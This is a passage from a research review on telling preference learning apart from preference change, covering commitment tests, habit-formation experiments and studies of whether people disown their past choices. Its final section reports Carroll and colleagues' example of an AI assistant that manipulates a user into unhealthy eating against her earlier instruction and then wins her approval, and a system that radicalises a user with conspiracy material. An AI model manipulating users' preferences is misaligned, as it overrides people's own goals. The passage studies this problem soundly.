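Halevy asked about money, which is worth much the same from one week to the next for students who aren't short of it. The value of a snack or an evening of jazz can depend on things people learn only on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a revised plan is then weak evidence of time inconsistency. They consider a person who chooses in advance by correctly averaging over how they might feel later. Suppose the options lie along one dimension and the person likes them less the further they are from a favourite, which is always true when there are only two options. Choices are then incompatible with this kind of averaging only if the person ranks one option above another in advance and always reverses that ranking later, whatever happens in between.

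Strack and Taubinsky's 2021 working paper illustrates this with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen. About half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% chose it when they had a surprise chance to revise. Many researchers have taken this as evidence that people give in to temptation. But suppose that on the day, each person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull, which makes the healthy snack better for them by 5. Otherwise, the unhealthy snack is better by 1. In advance, the average advantage of the unhealthy snack is

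0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

A person who doesn't know how they will feel should therefore plan to have the healthy snack. If 38% of people don't know, about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way. The people who switch planned sensibly and then chose with better information.

The same explanation works for much higher rates of reversal. Suppose people who planned to have the healthy snack choose the unhealthy one 99% of the time. The plan still makes sense if the unhealthy snack is better by 1 unit on the days they switch and the healthy one is better by more than 99 units on the rest. The explanation fails only if they always switch, because the plan is then never right. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind in which people always switched.

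Few people would believe a snack matters 99 times as much on one day in a hundred. But a list of choices doesn't show how much each one matters, so researchers have to measure or assume it, and their assumptions can decide the answer. In another example, a person plans to split a task equally between two periods, but when the time comes, does an average of 45% in the first. Researchers often describe such behaviour with a number that is 1 for someone with no special pull towards the present and lower for someone who puts work off. The same data imply any of several values from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the person learned between the two choices and how quickly effort becomes unpleasant.

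As a remedy, Strack and Taubinsky propose pricing the alternatives. Researchers ask people both in advance and on the day how much they would pay to get one snack instead of the other. Suppose a person would pay $1 in advance for the healthy snack. On the day, there is a 20% chance that they would pay $5 for it and an 80% chance that they would pay $1 for the unhealthy one instead. Their average price for the healthy snack on the day is then 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20. By the martingale property, a consistent person's price in advance should equal their average price on the day, so news about how they feel can't explain the drop from $1 to $0.20.

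The same test applies to the 100 pop listeners who had a free month of jazz. If they only learned their existing preferences, about half switched, but the average price they would pay to have pop instead of jazz should stay the same. If habit made jazz worth 6 to all of them, they should now be willing to pay to have jazz instead of pop.

Pricing works only if money is worth the same to people on both occasions. This assumption is reasonable for small sums paid well after the second choice, but less so for large sums or people who are short of cash. A failed test can also result from mistaken expectations, for instance if most listeners had underrated jazz. And a passed test doesn't show that tastes are fixed. In Strack and Taubinsky's model, a change in appetite plays the same role as a piece of news, so people who correctly foresee how their tastes might change will pass too.

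Researchers can also repeat the procedure to see whether the same people revise their plans each time. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger did this with food choices and found that people's tendency to switch to less healthy food correlated at only 0.2 to 0.33 across the two occasions. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people therefore explain 4% to 11% of the variation in revisions. The rest could be new information, passing appetites or noise, so one revised plan is weak evidence of whether a person is generally prone to temptation.

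### Bringing back the earlier conditions

Researchers can often restore the circumstances of the first choice. If pop cost less on Monday, they can bring back that price, and if the listener was less tired then, they can wait until the listener is rested. A return to pop would suggest that circumstances caused the switch. But researchers can't make the listener forget the friend's record. Someone who learned that jazz is worth 7 to them will stay with jazz, and so will someone who acquired a lasting taste for it.

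Whether an option is available at all is a particularly important circumstance. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to what they can get. He sees them as a problem for utilitarianism, which judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from a fox who no longer wants them seems to do the fox no harm, but the fox stopped wanting them only because they were out of reach.

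Adaptation of this kind should reverse when the option comes back, whereas a preference learned from experience should not. Suppose the pop channel closes and, after a month of jazz, our listener says pop was never much good. When the channel reopens, they should go back to pop if they had only adapted to its absence, but stay with jazz if they had discovered how much they enjoy it. The London Underground's reopening after the strike was a natural test of this kind, and most affected commuters returned to their old routes.

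In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey (2010) agrees that the attitudes in Elster's examples reverse quickly, but argues that critics of adaptive preferences conflate several processes. On his account, people in Elster's examples get into the habit of dwelling on the faults of what they can't have. They still want it, and readily admit this once they can have it. The fox instead forms a false belief about the grapes. Other people stop wanting what they can't get because wanting it makes them unhappy. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and defends it as often wise. These processes can lead to different choices when the option returns.

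| While pop was unavailable, the listener | What changed | When pop returns |
|---|---|---|
| Dwelt on its faults but still wanted it | Neither beliefs nor core preferences | They soon go back to pop |
| Came to believe wrongly that it had got worse | A belief | They go back after hearing it again |
| Stopped wanting it | A core preference | They may stay with jazz |
| Found that jazz was worth 7 to them | A belief about their own taste | They stay with jazz |

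A quick return to pop may therefore mean that the core preference never changed, and a listener who stays with jazz may have learned or adapted. Elster makes an exception for people who deliberately reshape their desires, as the Stoics recommended, but this exception concerns whether such preferences can be autonomous. A desire that someone has worked to give up may not return when the option becomes available again.

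While the pop channel is closed, researchers can't infer from the listener's choices how much they value pop, but they can ask what an evening of it would be worth to them. Researchers can also close and reopen the channel several times. If the listener's valuation of pop falls with each closure and recovers with each reopening, adaptation is a better explanation than learning, because after the first few rounds the listener has little left to learn about either channel.

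## Offering options that only one explanation makes attractive

Researchers can offer people a commitment option, which settles a later choice now. Someone who expects to learn about jazz will want a different commitment from someone who expects to grow fonder of it, so researchers can use this probe before anyone's choices have changed.

Suppose two listeners each have to plan what to hear on Monday and Tuesday evening, and pop is worth 5 to both of them on either evening. The first is a learner who doesn't know whether jazz is worth 7 or 1 to them, but will find out on Tuesday afternoon, when a friend plays them a record. The second knows that jazz is worth 4 to them on Monday and correctly expects it to be worth 7 on Tuesday, because their taste is changing. On Monday, the two listeners value four plans as follows.

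| Plan | Learner | Listener who foresees a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pop, then pop | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Jazz, then jazz | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 7 = 11 |
| Pop, then jazz | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| Pop, then a free choice | 5 + 6 = 11 | 5 + 7 = 12 |

The 6 in the learner's last row is an average. If the learner finds out from the record that jazz is worth 7, they will choose jazz on Tuesday. Otherwise they will choose pop, which is worth 5. With a free choice, the learner's plan is worth 1 more than their best fixed plan, and this difference is their value of flexibility. The listener who foresees a change gains nothing from a free choice, because they already know what they will choose. If researchers charge 0.5 for the free choice, the learner will pay, while the other listener will commit to pop and then jazz.

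### The commitment a learner never makes

Frick and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general result. They start from a broad model called Bayesian evolving utility, in which tastes can change in any way, but people know how likely each change is and judge each day's outcome by the tastes they will have that day. The value of having x today and choosing from a menu A tomorrow is then

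V(x, A) = U₀(x) + δ E[ max U₁(y) | I₀ ]

where y is any option in A, I₀ is what the person knows today, and δ is the weight they give to tomorrow (1 in the table). A special case, Bayesian evolving beliefs, describes a learner. U₀(x) and U₁(x) are then the person's estimates, today and tomorrow, of a fixed utility u(x).

Frick and colleagues identify the special case with an axiom about commitments. A person who can commit to pop on both days or to jazz on both days never commits to pop on one day and jazz on the other. The learner in the table obeys this axiom, because the mixed commitment has a value of 9 and a single-genre commitment has a value of 10. The listener who foresees a change breaks it, because the mixed commitment has a value of 12 and the single-genre commitments have values of 10 and 11.

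Learners obey the axiom because of the martingale property. Their estimates should not change on average, so when they commit in advance, they have to give jazz the same value on both evenings. If their estimates are a for pop and b for jazz, the three fixed plans are worth

Pop, then pop: a + δa

Jazz, then jazz: b + δb

Pop, then jazz: a + δb

Pop on both evenings beats the mixed plan if a is larger than b, and jazz on both evenings beats it if b is larger, so the mixed plan can at best tie.

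Frick and colleagues also prove the converse. If people fit the broad model and obey the axiom, researchers can describe them as learning about a fixed taste. The proof assumes that there are two outcomes everyone always ranks the same way, such as more money and less money. The result holds even if people's patience varies. Duraj extends the distinction to people whose beliefs about the world are also changing, and shows a way to compare how quickly two people learn their tastes.

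People break the axiom only if they expect their ranking of two options to reverse, so researchers can miss a small change. Suppose a listener expects the value of jazz to rise only from 4 on the first evening to 4.5 on the second. They will still choose pop on both evenings, since pop is worth 5. To detect the change, researchers need an option worth between 4 and 4.5, such as a lottery with an 86% chance of pop and a 14% chance of silence, which is worth 4.3 if silence is worth 0. The listener will then prefer the lottery followed by jazz, worth 8.8, to the lottery on both evenings, worth 8.6, or jazz on both, worth 8.5. Frick and colleagues include lotteries among the options partly for technical convenience, but the lotteries also make the probe more sensitive.

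### Repeated choices without commitment

Most records contain no commitments, so Frick and colleagues give a second test that needs only people's choices of that day's option. Suppose some people choose pop on Monday when jazz is also available, and on Tuesday they choose between just those two. If they are learners, at least some of them must choose pop again, which is the exact condition called consumption inertia.

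It also follows from the martingale property. On Monday, our learner estimates pop is better by 1. On Tuesday, they will find it is worse by 2 or better by 4, which averages to 1. An average above zero cannot come entirely from numbers below zero, so some learners must still prefer pop.

The second choice has to be between two options. Suppose a classical channel is also available, and a listener knows that one of jazz and classical is worth 7 to them and the other 1, but not which. On Monday they estimate both at 4 and choose pop. By Tuesday they know which one they like, and they will never choose pop if all three channels are available. If researchers offer only pop and jazz, the listener will return to pop half the time.

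This test is much weaker than the commitment probe. Learners pass it if even one in a thousand repeats their choice, but so do many people whose tastes really change. Suppose a listener's taste for jazz changes at random, so that each evening jazz is worth 4 or 7 with equal chance. When it is worth 4 they choose pop, and half the time they choose pop again the next evening. This is consumption inertia, and a learning model can fit their choices by assuming that the choice matters more on evenings when they choose pop.

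A commitment shows what this listener expects. On a Monday when jazz is worth 4, the listener expects it to be worth 5.5 on Tuesday. Pop followed by jazz is therefore worth 10.5, compared with 10 for pop on both evenings and 9.5 for jazz on both, so the listener commits to switching from pop to jazz.

Frick and colleagues distinguish inertia from consumption persistence, in which people who chose pop yesterday are more likely to choose it today than people who chose something else. Persistence reflects tastes that tend to stay the same from day to day. Learning and persistence can each occur without the other, so brand loyalty alone is not evidence of learning.

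### Preferring a larger menu

The idea of studying tastes through flexibility goes back to Kreps (1979). *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* considers people who choose a menu of options now and one option from that menu later. Someone might strictly prefer a menu with two options to a menu with either one alone. They would have no reason to if they knew which option they would want later. Kreps proved that people who consistently value larger menus behave as if they are uncertain about their future tastes. Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of a diner who doesn't know whether they will want salad or steak, and so prefers a restaurant that serves both.

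Researchers can use a preference for flexibility to detect uncertainty about later choices, but not to identify its source. The learner would pay for flexibility because they will discover their taste. The listener whose taste changes at random each evening would also pay, because pop followed by a free choice is worth 11 to them, while their best fixed plan is worth 10.5. Researchers should therefore ask people to choose among the fixed plans first, and ask separately what they would pay for a free choice.

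Researchers also can't infer from the price of flexibility how likely people think they are to switch, for the same reason that they couldn't infer the wife's beliefs from her insurance choice in Tsakas's example. To recover these beliefs, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) lets people's choices between menus depend on states of the world that researchers can observe.

Researchers who estimate the value of flexibility from data also have to choose their statistical model carefully. Frick and colleagues describe a student who has offers from two PhD programmes and can decide before or after the visit days. Waiting carries no penalty, and the student attends both visits anyway, so a rational learner waits. But many standard models add a separate random bonus to every action, including the act of committing. In the simplest such models, the student decides early more than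 half the time, because deciding early brings the better of two random bonuses sooner. A researcher using one of these models would expect early commitments even from learners.

### Tastes that change in no expected direction

The commitment probe cannot detect every change of taste, even in people with perfect foresight. Suppose a third listener knows that jazz is worth exactly 4 to them on Monday. By Tuesday their taste will have changed, and jazz will be worth either 7 or 1, with equal probability. They value the four plans at 10, 8, 9 and 11, as the learner does.

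This is a general problem, because the argument for the axiom uses only one fact about learners:

U₀(x) = E[ U₁(x) | I₀ ]

A learner satisfies this equation because of the martingale property. So does anyone whose tastes change in a way that makes the possible rises and falls cancel out on average. We can describe the taste this person has on Tuesday as a fixed taste u that they were learning about all along. Their value on Monday is then the average of u over the possibilities still open, which is the formula for learning. No choice among these plans can contradict this description, even though it is false.

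A commitment to switch is therefore evidence against pure learning, but refusing to commit is not evidence for pure learning. The probe works best for changes that people can predict, such as growing used to a bitter drink. It cannot detect a change that was equally likely to go either way.

An offer of earlier information can break the tie in this example. Suppose researchers offer to play the friend's record on Monday afternoon. A learner who discovers that jazz is worth 7 can choose it on both evenings, for a total of 14. A learner who discovers otherwise can choose pop twice, for a total of 10. The average is 12, compared with 11 for pop on Monday and a free choice on Tuesday, so a learner should pay up to 1 for the early hearing. The third listener should pay nothing, because they already know what jazz is worth to them on Monday and the record cannot predict Tuesday's change. This test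 works only if the record can teach the learner on Monday what they would otherwise learn on Tuesday, and if listening to it does not itself create a taste.

### Paying to try something for what it teaches

The learners in Frick and colleagues' main model receive the same information whatever they choose. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) studies people who find out how much they like something only by having it or something similar. These people may choose an option they expect to enjoy less because the experience will help them choose better later.

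In Cooke's example, Alice knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber, which has just come to her city. She thinks she will probably prefer the bus. She expects to start a new job tomorrow and walk to it, so she takes the bus to work today. During the day she learns that she will stay in her current job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. Her choice reversed within hours, though she learned nothing new about Uber and her tastes stayed the same. Trying Uber became more useful because she can now act on what she learns from it.

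We can calculate the same effect for our listener. If Monday is the only evening, they choose pop, because 5 is more than 4. If there are three evenings and they can learn about jazz only by listening to it, choosing pop every time is worth 15. Starting with jazz is worth 4 + ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 16, because after the first evening they can either stay with jazz for 14 or return to pop for 10. They should therefore start with jazz, even though they expect to enjoy it less that evening.

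Cooke shows that such experiments partly reveal a person's uncertainty about their tastes, even if nobody sees them choose between menus. A person who knew exactly how much they liked jazz would not give up a better evening to find out, but they might give one up to acquire the taste. Suppose a listener knows that jazz is worth 4 to them now and that one evening of it will raise its value to 7 from then on. Starting with jazz is then worth 4 + 7 + 7 = 18, which is also better than 15.

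Researchers can separate preference learning from preference change by offering a commitment to jazz for all three evenings. A listener who wants to learn values this at only 12 and would rather keep the later choices open. A listener who wants to acquire the taste still gets 18 and loses nothing by committing. Cooke makes a similar point about Alice. If she takes the bus today, she doesn't mind committing to the bus for tomorrow, perhaps by buying a monthly pass. If she tries Uber, she wants to keep both the bus and Uber as options. She may also want both after trying Lyft, a rival service, because she learns something about how much she would like Uber.

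In Cooke's model, one day's consumption affects the next day's preferences only through the information it provides. Cooke contrasts this with a model by Ke, in which people may also want variety or find that one good makes another more enjoyable.

### Variety, temptation and lack of foresight

A liking for variety can make a learner look like someone whose taste is changing, and satiation has a similar effect. Suppose the learner gets an extra 2 from hearing different music on the two evenings. Pop followed by jazz is then worth 9 + 2 = 11, which beats pop on both evenings.

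To check for this, researchers can also offer jazz followed by pop. The learner who likes variety values both orders at 11. The listener who foresees a growing taste for jazz values pop followed by jazz at 12, but the reverse order at 4 + 5 = 9. Researchers can also separate the two evenings by a few weeks, so that satiation wears off. Each channel must play comparable music on both evenings. If the jazz channel plays solo piano on Monday and big bands on Tuesday, a learner who prefers big bands has a reason to commit to switching from pop to jazz.

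People may also foresee a change in their taste and not want to act on it. The listener in the opening table judges Tuesday's music by Tuesday's taste. If they judged it by Monday's taste instead, they would value Tuesday's jazz at 4 but still expect to choose it on Tuesday if they could. Pop followed by a free choice would then be worth only 9 to them, and they would pay up to 1 to commit to pop on both evenings. A rational learner never pays to remove an option. However, people may also pay to remove options because they fear a passing temptation or expect to choose carelessly from a large menu, so this behaviour alone does not prove that their core preferences will change.

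The most serious practical problem is that people may not foresee that their preferences will change. A listener who wrongly expects jazz to stay at 4 will commit to pop on both evenings and see no benefit in a free choice, so on Monday they look like someone whose taste is known and stable.

Researchers can test foresight by comparing the menus people choose with what they later choose from them. For example, they could tell listeners that their plan has a 90% chance of taking effect and that otherwise they will get a free choice. If listeners who would not pay anything to keep jazz available often choose it when given the free choice, they failed to foresee that they would want it. Ahn and Sarver show how to use such combined data to identify when people have completely overlooked tastes that they turn out to have. But people can fail to foresee either a lesson or a change of taste, so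 this test cannot show which one caused the later choice.

### Preparing for a habit in West Bengal

*Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people foresee forming a habit, using a field experiment on handwashing among 2,943 households in 105 villages in West Bengal, India. Almost all the households had soap, and 79% of respondents said without prompting that it removes germs, but only 14% reported using it before eating. When asked why they did not wash with soap, 57% of households said they did not have the habit.

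In the researchers' model, each wash adds to a stock of habit that makes later washing easier, and the stock shrinks over time if people stop. Suppose washing takes an effort of 1 today and 3 tomorrow, but washing today reduces tomorrow's effort to 1. A household with no other reason to wash will not wash on either day. Now suppose washing tomorrow will earn it a reward worth 4. It will wash tomorrow whether or not it washes today, so washing today takes an effort of 1 and saves 2. A household that foresees the habit should therefore start today, while one that doesn't will wait until tomorrow.

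Earlier researchers looked for this kind of foresight in sales of cigarettes and alcohol, by checking whether people consumed more now when they were going to consume more later. But prices and sales often move together over time for other reasons. Hussam and colleagues cite Auld and Grootendorst, who found that the usual test would also classify milk as addictive. In the handwashing experiment, the researchers controlled the future reward and told people about it.

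Researchers gave some households a soap dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded each use. Two weeks later, they told a randomly chosen group that a monitoring service would start in about eight weeks. Surveyors would then visit every two weeks, report how often the household had washed at dinnertime, and mark the results on a calendar. Before the service began, households expecting it washed at dinnertime on a larger share of evenings than households with dispensers that did not expect it. The gap was 5.2 percentage points (22.5%) over the whole period and 8 points (39%) in the last three weeks.

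In other villages, households already earned a ticket for each evening they washed, exchangeable for household goods. The researchers told some of them that the reward would later triple, but this announcement had no detectable effect. Tripling the reward increased washing by only about 2 points over two months, so households may have seen little reason to prepare for it. Monitoring increased washing more, by 7 to 8 points. The pattern fits households that prepare only for rewards that matter to them, but only one of the two announcements produced evidence of foresight.

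Hussam and colleagues considered several other explanations. Households might have taken the announcement as a sign that handwashing was more valuable than they had thought. To prevent this, the researchers told all households with dispensers in those villages about the service at the start and said that a lottery would decide who received it. Some households might have thought that monitoring had already begun, but the researchers repeated the start date at each visit, wrote it on the dispenser and showed a video explaining it. The prospect of monitoring might also have simply reminded people to wash their hands, which is harder to rule out. Washing rose around surveyors' visits even in households that had only a dispenser, but the researchers argue that the promise of monitoring had an effect beyond such reminders.

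Several findings make it less likely that the households kept washing because they had discovered its benefits. They already rinsed their hands before meals and knew how to use soap, and their use of the new dispensers settled after about ten days. Those whose children's health improved most were no more likely to keep washing than those who saw smaller improvements. Even so, households may have practised to get a good first report, and may have expected washing to become easier without expecting to care more about clean hands. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people foresee their habits than that they foresee changes in their core preferences. *Rational Habit Formation* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022), the published version, keeps the conclusion that people anticipated the habit.

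Washing also continued after the rewards ended. While the rewards lasted, households that earned tickets washed at dinnertime 62% of the time, those that received only reports 45%, and those with only a dispenser 36%, according to Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*. In the first month without tickets, the households that had earned them washed 22.5 percentage points more often than those with only a dispenser, and 12 points more often over the next two months. The American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022) reports that the gap eventually closed but reopened the following winter, when the households that had earned tickets washed nearly twice as much as the others. Hussam suggests that children's colds prompted parents to wash again. The colds could have revived a habit, or reminded parents of something they had learned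 the winter before.

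## Asking people to judge their earlier choices

After someone's choices have changed, researchers can ask what the person now thinks of the old ones. Suppose our listener chose pop on Monday, chooses jazz today, and is asked about Monday's choice. If they have learned that jazz was worth 7 to them all along, they should say that they were wrong to choose pop, though the choice was sensible given what they knew. If jazz was worth only 4 to them on Monday and their taste has changed since, they should say that pop was the right choice for their taste at the time.

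Researchers can also ask what the person thinks of the change itself, or of whatever caused it. Approving of either one afterwards is called retrospective endorsement. A listener may be glad to have come to like jazz without thinking their earlier choice was wrong, so researchers should ask about the choice and the change separately.

### Questions that fix the standard

If researchers only ask whether the listener regrets choosing pop, the listener may judge that choice by their current taste. Someone who now loves jazz may feel that Monday evening was wasted, even though they enjoyed pop more than they would have enjoyed jazz at the time. The questions below specify which taste the listener should use.

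| Question | Answer if the listener learned | Answer if their taste changed |
|---|---|---|
| Which channel would you have enjoyed more on Monday, as you were then? | Jazz | Pop |
| Which channel should someone exactly like you on Monday choose, for one evening only? | Jazz | Pop |
| If your taste went back to what it was on Monday, but you kept your memories, which channel would you want? | Jazz | Pop |

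The advice covers only one evening because a listener whose taste has changed might otherwise recommend jazz as a way to acquire a taste for it. In the last question, the listener keeps their memories because a learner who forgot what they had found out would want pop again.

All three questions rely on what people know about their own past. A listener who had never heard jazz before the switch can't remember how much they would have enjoyed it on Monday, and may assume they always had their present taste. People sometimes even justify choices they never made. Where possible, researchers should compare the answers with ratings the person gave at the time.

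They should also ask people who say "I was wrong" what they were wrong about. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, divide a decision into understanding the options, judging which outcomes are better, and picking the best option by that judgement. On Monday, the listener might have thought the jazz channel played only solo piano, cared too much about what their friends liked, or picked pop without comparing the two. Correcting the false belief is learning, and the careless pick was a slip. But a listener who says they cared too much about their friends' tastes may be describing a change in values as if they had corrected an error. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could prove this kind of error. If someone understood their options and chose the best one by their own standard, it is hard to say what would show that the standard was wrong.

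### Showing people their conflicting answers

Economists have mostly studied these judgements with gambles, because the standard theory of rational choice implies that certain pairs of choices conflict. They show people such a pair and see whether the people call one of the choices a mistake. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) had 596 Cornell University students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions presented the same investments in two forms. One form might show a 50% chance of reaching a stage with a 50% chance of some yearly income, and the other a 25% chance of that income. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, initial answers to such pairs had conflicted 26.1% of the time.

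The researchers then showed students both answers and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could keep both answers, change either one, or switch both. The researchers included pairs that were already consistent, about half of the total, to check whether the question alone would make people revise. Returning students resolved 46.0% of the conflicts but changed only 1.9% of the consistent pairs. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of all those possible.

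Students also picked a reason for each revision from a list. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4% they said the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second answer to mean that thinking harder had helped students understand their preferences. But taken literally, that answer describes a preference change. The list should have offered "I now see what I wanted all along" and "I now want something different" as separate answers.

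Other evidence from the experiment fits better with students correcting mistakes than with their tastes changing. Benjamin and colleagues estimated a model in which each answer depends on the student's risk aversion and a random error. The variance of the errors fell by about 70% over the two sessions, while average risk aversion did not detectably change. But some students could have become more risk averse and others less, and the estimate depends on the form of the model. Students' final choices matched between sessions 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their initial choices. This suggests that they were converging on stable preferences, but a lasting change of taste during the first session could have had the same effect.

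Students did not treat every conflict as a mistake. Under one principle, the choice between two later investments should not depend on whether the student has first turned down a safe one. Students broke this principle in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, so some of them may really care about what they gave up. When students left a conflict in place, their most common reason (56.8%) was that the situations differed enough for them to want different choices.

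The students may have revised their choices partly to please the researchers. The screen told them they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in the second, which hinted at an error. Benjamin and colleagues regret that wording. The two forms also used the same letters for matching options, which may have hinted that the answers should agree.

### Choosing a rule before breaking it

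Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six standard rules of rational choice. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. Participants could let a rule choose between gambles for them or choose for themselves, with real money at stake. They also considered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the same situation. On average, about 85% selected each standard rule and about 10% selected each opposite.

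Participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

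Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people. It tested only the independence rule, which holds that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third gamble.

| Conflict with | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
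| Six opposite rules, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, participants were much more likely to say their choices were mistaken when the rule was sensible. A person who drops the rule is in effect saying that the choice was right and that the rule did not correctly describe what they wanted. Keeping both is harder to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some participants were tired, because participants left 31% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, though this difference could also be due to chance. In a version where keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, the figures were 33% and 65%.

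In the online results, people changed their choices to fit the independence rule no more often than to fit its opposite. Many may have been deferring to whichever rule was on the screen, so revising a choice to fit a rule may not mean that the person endorses it.

The laboratory results also differ widely between rules. Participants changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. They did so in only 29% of conflicts with dominance, the rule that someone should take a gamble if it offers at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every prize level. Yet 90% had selected dominance at the start, more than any other rule. Participants may not have understood how their choices broke it.

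In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data separately for each rule, weighting participants equally and accounting for repeated choices by the same person. They found clear evidence that people revised more for the standard rule than for its opposite only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 Americans, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and found the same pattern with smaller effects.

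For the other four rules, the lack of clear evidence doesn't show that people stand by their violations. Participants rarely selected the opposite rules, so there were few conflicts with those rules to use as a comparison. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, for example, people changed their choices in 79% of 52 conflicts with a rule about answering the same question consistently, and in 43% of 7 conflicts with its opposite. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules, even with help.

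### Giving people a reason to stand by their choice

People may have a good reason for breaking a rule that they don't see when the rule is on the screen. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the experiment to make such reasons visible. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look good by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". They also used gambles that could lead to regret, such as these:

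| Chance of each outcome | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first therefore dominates the second. But someone who takes the first may win nothing and see that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting their choice in this way has a reason to take the second.

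The main analysis covered 237 participants in Germany and four rules. Initial support for the rules ranged from 40% to 83%. In the final stage, participants reviewed together all their choices relevant to a rule, whether or not they had broken it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up supporting the rule and following it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They could classify only about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke a rule, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% did so only intentionally. Dominance was the exception, with about as many mistakes as intentional violations.

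Part of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it, which left out anyone who rejected the rule from the start. Herweg and colleagues included those people. But they would also count someone as breaking the rule intentionally if that person never selected it and skipped through the final stage without changing anything. The experiments don't give a general rate at which people disown their choices, because the rate depends on the rule, the gambles and the reasons people can see at the time.

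### Other signs of a mistake

Researchers could look for mistakes without asking people to revise anything. Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways to do this in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's goals and pursued them with perfect skill would have chosen differently.

They applied the methods to two common patterns. One is reluctance to take small gambles that pay off on average. The other is the common ratio effect, the inconsistent choices between safer and riskier gambles that Van de Kuilen and Wakker studied.

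| Method | Verdict on the two patterns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether people misunderstood the task | Not mistakes | In similar tasks without risk, it missed many choices that were objectively wrong |
| Ask how confident people are in their choices | People who *don't* show the patterns look mistaken | Low confidence often has other causes |
| See whether the patterns also appear in similar tasks without risk, where they are objectively wrong | Mistakes | The patterns largely disappeared when people understood that these tasks involved no risk |

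The results on confidence matter most for interviews about past choices. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often reported low confidence because they were unsure that a gamble would turn out well, because the options seemed almost equally good, or because they were unsure what they wanted. A listener who says they were never sure about choosing pop may mean any of these, and only a follow-up question can show whether they think the choice was wrong.

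### When an altered person approves

A person whose values have changed will usually judge the change by the new values. This is the main objection to retrospective endorsement, and it is especially serious when the system asking for approval also caused the change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health leads to more satisfaction than constant encouragement, so it supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. She then approves of the assistant's influence, though her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying.

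If a system showed Bob conspiracy theories and he came to believe them, he would pass even the questions about Monday's choice. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, while the believer would always want to see it, even if he stopped believing. Our listener can say "if I lost my taste for jazz, play me pop", because the taste is their only reason for choosing jazz. The believer, however, thinks the material is worth seeing whatever his own attitude to it, so he would say that he was wrong before and give the same advice to someone in his earlier position, just as a learner would.

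Bob may only have acquired false beliefs, which would still count as learning. But someone whose values had changed could give the same answers. A new vegetarian may say that they were wrong to eat meat and would be wrong to start again, without having learned any new facts about animals.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when a person's evaluations change. Five differ mainly in which of those evaluations count. Suppose a system shows Bob conspiracy material three times, and he rates each showing −100 as his original self and 100 as a believer.

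| Whose ratings count | Bob's total | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | −300 | The system holds people to views they might outgrow |
| The person at the end | 300 | Any influence is acceptable if it produces approval |
| The person at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Later approval outweighs early objections |
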